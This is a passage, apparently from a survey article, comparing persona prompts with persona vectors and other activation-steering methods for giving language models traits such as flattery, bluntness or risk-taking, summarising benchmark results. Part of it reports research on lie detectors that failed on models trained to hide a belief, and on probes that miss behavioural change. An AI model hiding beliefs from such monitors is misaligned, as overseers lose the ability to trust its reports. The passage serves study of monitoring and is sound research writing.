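Another 2026 post on LessWrong, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, reports a different failure. It compares falsehoods that a historical character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a probe that separates them must be tracking the character rather than the facts. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on such characters changed what the model said but barely moved the truth probes. Ghosh, by contrast, got similar results with prompts and with a light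 form of fine-tuning, and it isn't clear why the findings differ. This second failure is worse for an operator because the probe would miss the change in behavior. A probe that tracks the behavior is useful even if it plays no part in causing it.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar weakness in lie detectors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models that prompts had induced to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. They then tried the detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief, after checking that each model held it. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (0.5 is guessing), and Cooney and colleagues attribute part of that to having used the same reasoning to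 verify the beliefs.

A flattery vector made from prompted examples may likewise be much worse at detecting flattery in a model that learned to flatter in post-training, as the default assistant did.

### Describing risk and taking it

Kocielnik and colleagues' study of risk-taking shows that the source of a vector also matters. They made vectors in several ways and tested them on personality and risk questionnaires and on two gambling games, in which the models chose how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. They counted an effect only if it was far outside the range that random vectors produced.

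Five of the methods started from descriptions of a person, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure", and one of these five followed the persona-vector procedure. Across two games and four models, the directions from these methods passed none of the 40 tests of behavior, but they passed 31 of 40 tests on the questionnaires. Steering made the models describe themselves as bolder without making them gamble more.

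Kocielnik and colleagues made directions from the models' own choices by comparing activations in games where a model tended to turn over many cards with those where it turned over few. By contrast, these directions changed behavior in all 16 tests but had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Only 7% of the effect on behavior carried over from one game to the other, so the directions probably encode something closer to "turn over more cards" than a general willingness to take risks.

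Directions made from instructions for a specific game, such as "Take maximum risks", seemed to affect both. But much of their effect on behavior came from cues about quantity. After the researchers removed twelve such cues from the directions, 32% of the effect remained, compared with 74% for directions made from the models' own choices.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that changed a model's behavior with one that changed its self-description, giving the two opposite signs. In 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model, behavior and self-description shifted in opposite ways. For example, a model could describe itself as more cautious while gambling more. A model's description of its own character is therefore poor evidence of how it behaves.

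The study used these directions to steer models, not to monitor them, so it doesn't show that readings along the directions would fail to predict behavior. It also covers only one trait, mid-sized models and single decisions. A persona vector can change choices. In the game of dividing $100, Sun and Zhang's altruism vector raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55.

Their forgiveness vector worked less well. In several games, stronger steering raised the judge's forgiveness ratings but made the model's choices less forgiving. After a betrayal, for example, the steered model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence, then sent the other player a cautious sum of about $30. The judge was rating how forgiving the answer sounded. Because the persona-vector procedure uses a judge to select its examples, a vector can also measure tone.

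To check a flattery or honesty reading, the operator therefore needs a measure of frankness that doesn't depend on tone. They could plant a serious plot hole in some drafts, give all the drafts to the reviewer under the same persona prompt, and see whether the readings differ when a review fails to mention the plot hole.

If they are, the operator can use the reading to choose which reviews to check. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis has a similar use for whole characters. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports that movement along this axis predicts persona drift. But even a reading that predicts flattery well does not prove that the direction causes it. To test that, the operator would have to change the activations along the direction and see whether the reviewer starts mentioning the plot hole.

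## Which method produces the requested trait more reliably, and why?

In direct comparisons on small open models, a persona prompt usually produces the requested trait more reliably than a plain persona vector added at one layer. Steering methods trained on examples come much closer to matching prompts, and a few of the newest score higher. One of the best methods reproduces what a successful prompt does inside the model. The research that produced it also helps explain why the plain vector is less reliable.

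### Steering toward 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues also used AxBench to compare prompting with steering in the same two models (Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B), with 500 concepts for each layer they tested. The model had to answer ordinary requests while working a concept into its answers. For prompting, they had another language model write instructions to do this and put them before the request. For steering, they left the request unchanged and added a vector.

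A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction in the request, and whether it was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

> score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 1 and 2 is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and the score is 0 if any rating is 0. This matters because steering can easily produce one quality at the expense of another. A fluent answer about taxes that never mentions the Golden Gate Bridge would score 0, and so would a fluent passage about the bridge that ignores the question about taxes, whereas an ordinary average would give each 1.33.

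Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that worked best on five requests, and tested it on another five. They didn't tune the prompts this way, which gave steering an advantage. Prompting still scored much higher. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it scored 1.075, while difference-in-means vectors scored 0.322. At layer 20 of the smaller model, the scores were 0.731 and 0.178. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the 9B model with new prompts, which averaged 93 tokens, and reports a score of 1.079, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of prompts.

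Even so, 1.075 is only a little over half the maximum. When Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same test and looked at the ratings separately, prompted answers averaged 1.86 for following the instruction but 1.06 for including the concept. So the model often left the concept out or barely included it, despite explicit instructions.

The difference-in-means score doesn't settle how well persona vectors work, for two reasons. First, many of AxBench's concepts are closer to topics than to dispositions. Second, Wu and colleagues made their vectors from passages written by two different models. GPT-4o mini wrote the passages that contained a concept, and the Gemma model wrote those without it, usually in answer to different requests. Subtracting the averages would therefore also capture differences between the two models' writing styles. In the persona-vector procedure, one model writes both sets of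 responses to the same questions, so the resulting vector should contain fewer unrelated differences.

The judge is another source of doubt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) summarizes a check in which five people each rated 30 steered answers from Gemma 2 9B. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the correlation among the people (0.57). This is reassuring about the judge but less so about the ratings, since people evidently disagree a good deal about what counts as a well-steered answer. A gap of 0.75 between prompting and a plain vector is probably large enough to trust, but I would be more cautious about a difference of 0.05.

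The outcome also depends on how good the text has to be. AxBench sets no minimum rating for fluency or for following the instruction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested the effect of setting one for both. With a minimum of 1.0, all 50 concepts still passed for every steering method, and no method lost more than a tenth of its advantage over the unsteered model. Above 1.2, the losses rose sharply, and the methods that steered most strongly lost the most.

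### Better directions

A low steering score can mean that researchers chose a poor direction. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are networks that split a model's activations into thousands of features without labelled examples, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. In AxBench, steering with these features scored only 0.191 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labeled the features of the same model using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic, such as "baseball". A feature got a tag as its label if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. For several of the sites, steering with the relabeled features scored about as well as AxBench's version of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored roughly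 0.6. But prompting also improved with these simpler labels and stayed ahead. They also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some answers that clearly matched the requested topic.

Another approach is to train the vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a method called RePS that learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. While the vector is active, training adjusts its numbers to increase

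> Δ = β × (log-probability per token of the answer with the concept) − (log-probability per token of the ordinary answer)

The weight β is the difference between the log-probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the two whole answers, with a minimum of 1. If these are −40 for the ordinary answer and −60 for the one with the concept, β is 20. Training therefore gives the most weight to the answers the model would be least likely to write by itself. In the other half of training, the program removes the direction from the activations and rewards the ordinary answer, so that the same vector can also suppress the concept.

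An earlier method, BiPO, measured each answer's probability relative to its probability under the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this keeps the steered model too close to its usual behavior, which is a problem when the aim is, for example, to make it mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. They also varied the steering strength at random during training, which made training more stable.

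At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the RePS vectors scored 0.892, the BiPO vectors 0.217 and the difference-in-means vectors 0.322. Vectors that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained only to predict the answers with the concept scored 0.788. Most of RePS's improvement over difference-in-means therefore came from training the vector, and the rest came from the RePS objective.

Prompting kept its lead in most settings. On Gemma 3 27B, it scored 1.547 against 1.269 for RePS. The exception was layer 10 of the 2B model, where RePS scored 0.756 and prompting 0.698. The 27B scores are not directly comparable with those for the smaller models, because Wu, Yu and colleagues tested the 27B model on 100 concepts and allowed much longer answers. Gemma 3 27B is also the largest model in any of these comparisons but far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, and it is unknown whether steering would fall further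 behind in those. The ranking can also change when a user tries to override the operator's instructions, where RePS vectors have some advantages.

### Where a prompt pushes

Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting may be an unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. They call steering "controlled damage". This is plausibly part of the explanation, because a prompt uses abilities the model already has, while a vector can produce combinations of activations that rarely or never occurred in training. Whether the comparison is fair doesn't matter to an operator, though, because the model comes already trained to follow instructions.

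Heyman and Vandeputte's more specific explanation is that a persona prompt's push varies in strength across the reply, while a plain vector's push stays constant. The prompt pushed hardest at sentence-ending punctuation and at branching points, where the reply could turn toward the trait or away from it.

The prompt's effect also varies between layers. Layers where it added a great deal alternated with layers where it added almost nothing, except at the first few tokens of the question. Chen and colleagues had chosen the steering layer for each combination of model and trait by testing which worked best. In eight of nine combinations, that layer was the last one where the prompt contributed strongly, or the one right after it.

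To imitate the uneven push, Heyman and Vandeputte's trained function λ gives each token its own strength:

> h′ = h + α λ(h) v
>
> λ(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

Training sets the list of numbers w and the number b, and α still controls the overall strength. If h · w + b is negative, the program adds nothing at that token.

Suppose that a model is about to tell a writer "Your opening is wonderful", and take the flattery vector v = (2, 0) from the earlier example. Let w = (0, 0.5), b = −0.5 and α = 1. The second number in each activation now indicates how close the reply is to a branching point:

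| Token | Activation h | λ(h) | Token-specific push | Constant push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your" | (1, 0.4) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| "opening" | (1, 1.6) | 0.3 | (0.6, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| "is" | (1, 4) | 1.5 | (3, 0) | (1.2, 0) |

Both methods push by an average of 1.2 per token. But after "is", where the next word could be "wonderful" or "slow", the constant vector supplies only 40% of the token-specific push. Raising the constant push to 3 would make up for this, but it would also apply a push of 3 at "Your" and "opening", where there is little to decide, and the total push would be 2.5 times as large. This is a likely reason why strong steering with a constant vector makes text incoherent before the trait fully appears.

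### Testing traits at equal coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte tested the idea in three models, on three traits from the persona-vector work (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). They trained the steering on answers each model gave under a persona prompt, after a judge had done the usual filtering. The steering therefore learned only from answers where the prompt had worked, which gave it a chance to do better than the prompt.

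Comparing trait scores at a single arbitrary strength would be misleading, because a stronger push can raise the trait score while ruining the text. Heyman and Vandeputte instead searched for the strength at which each method's answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. These are the trait scores at that point, out of 100, averaged over the three traits:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
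|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained token-specific push, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained token-specific push, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Persona prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

For the trained methods, these are the versions trained to reproduce the prompt's activations. Versions trained only to make the prompted answers likely usually did worse on this test.

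The plain vector does much worse than the prompt in every model. The best trained methods match the prompt in the Llama models and clearly beat it in Qwen. When the steering acts at one layer, varying it by token helps a lot. When it acts at all layers, constant vectors do nearly as well as token-specific ones, and slightly better in the smallest model. Uneven pushes therefore can't explain the whole gap between the plain vector and the prompt. Training and the use of many layers matter at least as much.

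Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each method's changes to the activations were from the prompt's, on a scale where 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means no closer than leaving the model unsteered. When they added a single constant vector, the error rose above 1 at that layer, then fell below 1 in later layers. This suggests that later layers partly convert a uniform change into one that varies between tokens. With vectors at all layers, this conversion can happen many times. The token-specific method came closest to the prompt. From layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B onward, it matched the activations under one sycophantic prompt better than a differently worded sycophantic prompt did.

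The gap between the plain vector and the prompt also depends on how coherent the text must be. When Heyman and Vandeputte accepted a coherence of 80, the vector's trait scores rose to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8. The last, for Qwen, is above the prompt's 71.6, though the text is less coherent. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately measured plain vectors on the same three traits and required a mean coherence of at least 75. The average trait scores were 41.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, 64.0 for Qwen3 8B and 68.2 for Gemma 3 4B, but scores differed widely between traits. In Qwen3 8B, the plain vector scored 89.9 for sycophancy but 3.3 for evil.

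All of these scores come from judge models. Heyman and Vandeputte used the same judges to select training answers and to grade the results, so some of the improvement could reflect a better fit to what those judges score highly. The tests also measured how well each method adds an unwanted trait. The operator of the draft reviewer wants to remove flattery from an assistant that already has it, and a method that adds flattery well may not remove it as well.

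### Methods that outscore prompts

The all-layer, token-specific method also beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 1.120 against 1.075 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.871 against 0.731 in the 2B model. The gain came from including the concept more often. In the 2B model, the average concept rating rose from 0.72 to 1.06, while the instruction-following rating fell from 1.76 to 1.43.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports even higher scores. Its method, FLAS, trains a network that reads a description of the concept and changes each activation depending on its current value. On the 9B model, FLAS scored 1.185 for concepts it had trained on. For new concepts it scored 1.113, compared with 1.091 for prompting, but the ratings are too noisy for that difference to mean much. On the 2B model, its lead over prompting on new concepts was larger (1.015 against 0.762).

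A method that scores high on AxBench can still do poorly at producing traits. Jin and colleagues tested a version of FLAS without special training on personas. In Llama 3.1 8B, its trait score was only 13.3 under their coherence requirement, less than a third of the plain vector's score. After they trained it on answers that expressed the traits, it scored 75.1. This is fairly strong evidence that steering a model toward topics is a different task from steering it toward dispositions, at least for trained methods.

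Jin and colleagues tested whether their steering method could produce a trait at a precise intensity, which is hard to do with a prompt, but they did not compare the method with prompts. They measured the trait score at several steering strengths on one set of questions, then used the resulting curve to choose the strength for a requested score. On new questions, requests for sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 in Qwen3 8B produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Over seven traits and three models, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points, counting only the targets the method could reach, which were 14 to 22 of the 28 per model. An operator who found the reviewer a little too harsh could use such a curve to reduce the harshness by a known amount.

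### Formatting rules, and using both methods

Prompts have a clearer advantage when the operator gives detailed instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte tested steering on formatting rules such as answering without commas or dividing the answer into a certain number of sections. A script can check most such rules, so these results don't depend on a judge's taste. In Gemma 2 9B, prompting reached 85.7% accuracy and the best trained steering method reached 71.9%. In the other three models, the best steering method came within a few points of prompting or beat it.

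Steering has difficulty partly because some rules contain a number. A direction for "divide the answer into sections" can't specify two sections in one case and three in another. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the rules that need such details, their all-layer method beat prompting in three of the four models. Much of the reviewer's persona prompt is similarly hard to convey with a vector. For example, a vector for bluntness would not supply the rule "Begin with the most serious problem", which concerns the order of the review.

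The operator can also use both methods at once. Heyman and Vandeputte added their single-layer, token-specific steering to a prompt that already stated the rule, with these effects on accuracy:

| Model | Prompt alone | Steering alone | Both | Coherence, prompt alone → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 84.6 → 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 88.6 → 84.5 |
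| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 81.5 → 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 94.8 → 94.6 |

Combining steering with a prompt was more accurate than either method alone in all four models, though it reduced coherence by anywhere from a negligible amount to about six points. In Phi-3-mini, a trained constant vector at one layer did nothing by itself (11.6% accuracy, compared with 11.9% for the unsteered model), but adding it to the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.9%. These tests used formatting rules rather than traits, so the results only suggest that a bluntness vector would strengthen a prompt asking for blunt reviews.

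### One belief, shifted in two ways

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a theory of why the two methods work together. They treat the model as having a degree of belief that a certain persona is speaking. Text in the prompt is evidence for or against that persona, as in the simulated-character view of Marks and colleagues. Steering changes the prior, which is the persona's probability before any evidence.

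Bayes' rule makes the two effects easy to combine if one works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the persona is speaking divided by the probability that it isn't. In this form, the prior and the evidence simply add up:

> log-odds = b + aα + γN^(1−δ)

Here b is the starting point with no steering and no examples of the persona's behavior in the prompt, α is the steering strength, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. N is the number of examples, and γ is their weight as evidence. The exponent contains δ, which is between 0 and 1, because each further example adds less than the one before.

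If the log-odds of a behavior start at −4, its probability is about 2%. A vector that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability to 12%, and so does a set of examples that adds 2. Using both raises the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 50%.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and steered it with difference-in-means vectors. They then asked the model whether it would say a new statement and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They fitted the formula's four numbers for each of five personas and used them to predict the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results.

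The formula also predicts how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not. If b = −4, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the evidence from N examples equals the square root of N, so the persona reaches even odds at 16 examples. A vector that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this number to 4, and one that subtracts 2 increases it to 36. In the experiment, the predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

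On this theory, a prompt and a vector have the same kind of effect, so it is puzzling that plain vectors do so much worse in the persona tests. Answer length may explain the difference. Bigelow and colleagues measured a single word, the one that determines whether the answer shows the trait. A written review has hundreds of tokens, and most of them don't determine this. The vector still steers the model at those tokens, which can damage the text without making the trait more likely. If this is right, the shared-belief theory and Heyman and Vandeputte's account are compatible, but nobody has yet tested them together on long answers.

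The theory has limits even for single words. The formula fails when the steering is too strong, and in one model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also used examples of a persona's answers as evidence, whereas a persona prompt usually describes the character. A close fit between the formula and the probabilities doesn't prove that anything inside the model corresponds to a belief.

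The results for formatting rules match the formula only roughly. In Phi-3-mini, token-specific steering alone raised accuracy from 11.9% to 62.8%. By the formula, adding the same shift in log-odds to the prompt should raise accuracy from 72.5% to about 97%, but Heyman and Vandeputte measured 89.8%. This is a loose test because the accuracy is an average over many rules, while the formula describes one behavior at a time.

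If the effects add up even approximately, an operator can judge whether a vector is worth adding from how well the prompt already works. A vector that adds 1 to the log-odds would raise a reviewer's rate of frank reviews from 60% to about 80%. The same vector would raise a rate of 99% to only 99.6%, and any harm it did to the writing would probably outweigh that gain.

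## Which kinds of character can each method reach?

A plain persona vector works best when the character is a single trait, such as extraversion or a tendency to flatter, and worst when it is a particular person. Persona prompts score about equally well across most kinds of character, but judge models assign those scores, and a high score doesn't show that an imitation of a real person is accurate.

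### Fifty behaviors in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, compared the two methods on 50 behaviors in five categories. One category is the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists commonly use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The others are misaligned behaviors such as deception and sycophancy, persona archetypes such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style choices such as double spacing.

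For prompting, they put one line of the form "You are [persona description]" before each question. For steering, they made a vector for each behavior by the usual procedure, with five prompts for the behavior and five against it, and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100. These are the average trait scores for four of the categories:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
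|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering scores slightly higher than prompting in the first two rows but 22 points lower on archetypes and 38 points lower on public figures. The gaps were larger for individual behaviors. Steering raised hallucination more than 60 points above its prompted level, but left "Marie Curie" and "doctor" 40 to 60 points below theirs. Among style cues, steering handled double spacing well but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

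The steered answers were also much less coherent and relevant. Their coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88 for prompted answers, and their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. A model steered to be a blunt reviewer might therefore fail to address the draft. Unlike Heyman and Vandeputte, Bas and Novak didn't compare the methods at equal coherence, so steering's small leads for personality and misaligned behavior are weak evidence that it is better even in those two categories.

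Bas and Novak also tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. The fall is unsurprising, since a judge can't find much extraversion in garbled text. Vectors made from more examples tolerated stronger steering. Averaging over more examples cancels more of the accidental differences between the two sets of examples, so less of the steering goes in irrelevant directions.

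The results at different strengths don't fit the table well. Archetypes and style cues peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. Bas and Novak don't explain the discrepancy. The ranking of the categories is therefore uncertain, except that public figures came last in both sets of results.

### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector shifts a model's dispositions but does not supply knowledge. An extraverted speaker sounds extraverted on almost any subject, so pushing the model in one direction can help throughout an answer. Playing Marie Curie requires different facts at different points, such as facts about Warsaw in one sentence and radium in another.

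The model evidently has such facts, because a one-line prompt was enough for a score of 89.1. The vector seems to lack a way to retrieve them. A prompt keeps the name "Marie Curie" in the input, where the model can draw on it at every token. A vector is an average over many answers, so it preserves what they have in common and dilutes the rest. If 5 of 100 answers mention radium, it contributes to the average at a twentieth of the strength it has in those answers.

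But the plain vector may have been a weak method. In the same Llama model, with coherence held at 80, Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific push at one layer averaged 99.1 on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, about twice the plain vector's score. They tested no public figures, so nobody knows how much of Marie Curie's character a better method would recover. The AxBench results give some reason for optimism, though they come from a much easier task than playing a person. Trained vectors came fairly close to prompts at getting a model to mention specific subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

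Results from one model and one layer can't establish which kinds of character each method can reach. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behavior. Bas and Novak acknowledge that other layers might suit the categories that steered badly. They also name the prompted models inconsistently. They call the stronger one GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4.1 in others, and the Llama is the 8B model in the text but LLaMA-2-70b in a caption. The caption is probably a mistake, but if it were right, the 38-point gap would be partly due to comparing two different models.

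The personality result has some independent support. *The Steerable Self* steered small Llama models up and down on each of the Big Five traits, and adding a vector raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer.

Bas and Novak originally called their paper *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They changed the title on the paper's listing with the January 2026 revision, but the document itself still has the old one. The new title fits the evidence better because it no longer presents the explanation as a finding.

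### Can the vector's geometry predict success?

Across 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found no relationship between how well a trait steers and how far apart the averages for its two sides lie (r = −0.045, where 0 means no linear relationship). Measuring that distance is therefore unlikely to help an operator predict which vectors will steer well.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found a useful predictor. Steering worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the line between their averages. The paper measures this with d′, the distance between the averages divided by the spread of the individual examples. In the two-number example, the flattering and candid averages are 2 apart, but the overlap also depends on the spread. If individual responses typically fall within 0.5 of their average, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap.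 If they typically fall within 4 of it, d′ is 0.5 and many candid responses lie further in the flattering direction than many flattering ones.

Bas and Novak also define separation in two ways, as a difference between activations and as a difference between the examples' trait scores. Their null result is therefore a reason to distrust raw distance, but it provides little evidence about d′. In Zeng and colleagues' 53-trait audit, a regression on several features of the vectors predicted steerability with a rank correlation of about 0.6 over 32 traits.

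### Traits the model already has

A steered score of 90.8 is less impressive if the model scores nearly as high without steering. Bas and Novak compare steering only with prompts, but Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b show each of 53 traits without steering. The traits describe therapists, elementary-school teachers, AI agents working on tasks, and speakers in general.

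Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains at most 10 points when the strength goes from 0 to 2.5, averaged over the layers they tested. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. An intractable one starts below 70 and gains less than that, or yields no usable vector. The counts were:

| Domain | Qwen3 8B: natural | steerable | intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural | steerable | intractable |
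|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17 traits) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Teacher (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Extraction can fail when safety training stops a model from writing examples of the trait. This is why "evil" is missing from the general traits for gpt-oss-20b, which leaves 18.

A psychologist who had not seen the results rated seven of the therapist traits desirable and ten undesirable. The same six traits were natural in both models, including empathy and trustworthiness, and the psychologist had rated all six desirable. The seventh desirable trait was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist thought desirable only in moderation. The models' defaults matched the psychologist's judgments on 16 of 17 traits. Six traits picked at random would all be among the seven desirable ones only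 about once in 1,800 tries, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but the judgments are one person's opinion.

Steering had its largest effects on behavior that developers try to train out. It raised Qwen's scores for hyperbole by 42 points, impoliteness by 41 and hallucination by 39, and gpt-oss-20b's scores for hyperbole by 46 and sycophancy by 33. The scale explains part of this pattern, because a trait that starts at 80 can gain at most 20 points. But that limit doesn't explain why steering gpt-oss-20b toward humor lowered its humor score by 27 points.

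This suggests another reading of Bas and Novak's results, in which steering may match prompts on misaligned behavior because the prompts are unusually weak there. Prompts averaged only 69.4 on that category, compared with 88 or 89 on the others in the table. A chat model can refuse or only partly follow an instruction to deceive people, but a vector gives it no instruction to refuse.

The audit is only partly encouraging for the draft reviewer. Impoliteness is easy to add, but the operator wants to remove flattery, and Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test negative strengths. They also did not compare the trait vectors with random ones, and gpt-oss-20b judged both its own answers and Qwen's. The unsteered model's score on 20 to 40 questions predicted the label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. An operator can therefore use a short test to check whether a trait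 is already present before making a vector for it.

### Combining traits

Most characters need more than one trait, and the simplest way to combine traits is to add their vectors. The 19 general traits form 171 pairs, and Zeng and colleagues tested all of them in Qwen3 8B, adding both vectors at layer 20 at the full strength of 2.5. They compared each trait's score in the pair with its best score alone:

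- In 64 pairs, both traits stayed at 50 or above and neither lost more than 20 points.
- In 67 pairs, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20.
- In 40 pairs, both lost more than 20.

All 40 pairs that failed in the last way combined two steerable traits, such as evil with sarcastic or evil with sycophantic. Pairs that included a natural trait never failed in this way, but they hardly test whether two vectors can work together, because the model expresses a natural trait without any vector. Of the 120 pairs of steerable traits, only 35 kept both traits.

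The failures may also come from steering too strongly. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one 1.4 times as long, and vectors that point partly the same way add up to an even longer one. The pairs therefore steered the model considerably more strongly than any single trait in the audit, and even a single vector at the strength used may already damage the text. Halving both strengths might prevent some of the failures, but Zeng and colleagues tested pairs at only one setting.

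Vectors can interfere at low strength too, if they overlap. Suppose the operator subtracts half of the flattery vector (2, 0), a push of (−1, 0), and then decides that the reviewer should at least be polite. If the politeness vector is (1, 1), adding it brings the total to (0, 1), so the reviewer becomes more polite but the reduction in flattery is gone. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding vectors succeeded when they were nearly perpendicular, and other work in which the Big Five directions depended on one another. It therefore makes a separate vector for each combination of traits. For the reviewer, that would mean comparing responses that are both frank and polite with responses that are neither.

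A persona prompt can state a combination of traits in one sentence ("be frank about the writing and courteous to the writer"), but the model may not follow both halves, especially if people rarely combine the two.

### Personas whose attributes do not fit together

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) studied characters with an unexpected attribute, such as a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because of worries about the power grid. They call an answer incongruous if it is the person's real view but rare among people with that background. On the simulated-character view, these personas should be hard to produce with a prompt, because "climate activist" is strong evidence for a whole set of opinions and the model fills in the usual ones.

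Chu and colleagues took their characters from the American Trends Panel, a survey of people in the United States. They gave three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters a respondent's backstory and asked them to predict that person's survey answers. With the backstory alone, accuracy averaged between 27% and 29% across ordinary and incongruous answers. On political questions, all three models scored 13.8%, as they would if they gave the same answer for everyone.

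Their method, QuirkyMind, raised the averages to between 38% and 41%. It trains a small network to turn a summary of the backstory into extra input vectors, which the model processes alongside the ordinary tokens. It does not use persona vectors. Training alternates between two tasks. One moves the model's internal representation of the persona closer to the person's true answer than to the wrong ones, and the other trains the model to write that answer. A light fine-tuning step then adapts the model to the questions. Fine-tuning without those two tasks left Llama at about 28%, so the gain did not come only from practice with the survey. However, the full method used several rounds of questions and answers, and that extra context may explain some of the improvement.

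Personas without such conflicts don't need the extra training. On PersonaChat, a set of dialogues whose characters are mostly lists of compatible facts, ordinary fine-tuning was right 99.9% of the time and QuirkyMind 97.6%.

Persona vectors may have the same weakness as prompts, since they are made from prompted answers. If the model's idea of a frank reviewer includes contempt for romance novels, the vector probably will too. An operator could specify in the prompt that the frank reviewer likes romance novels, but even with 41% accuracy, a model will probably often miss this exception.

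### Imitating a particular person

Real people have many such exceptions. Suppose the operator wants the reviewer to imitate a particular editor, and has that editor's permission and twenty years of their letters to authors. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) argues that no set of inputs fully captures a person, so the aim should be answers close enough to the person's own to be useful. Several research groups have tested how close a model can get, mostly with prompts.

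Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built imitations of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, 279 of them about personality. They put all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, in the prompt. In 19 new studies, they asked the people and their imitations the same questions, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing news. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so an imitation that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

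| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

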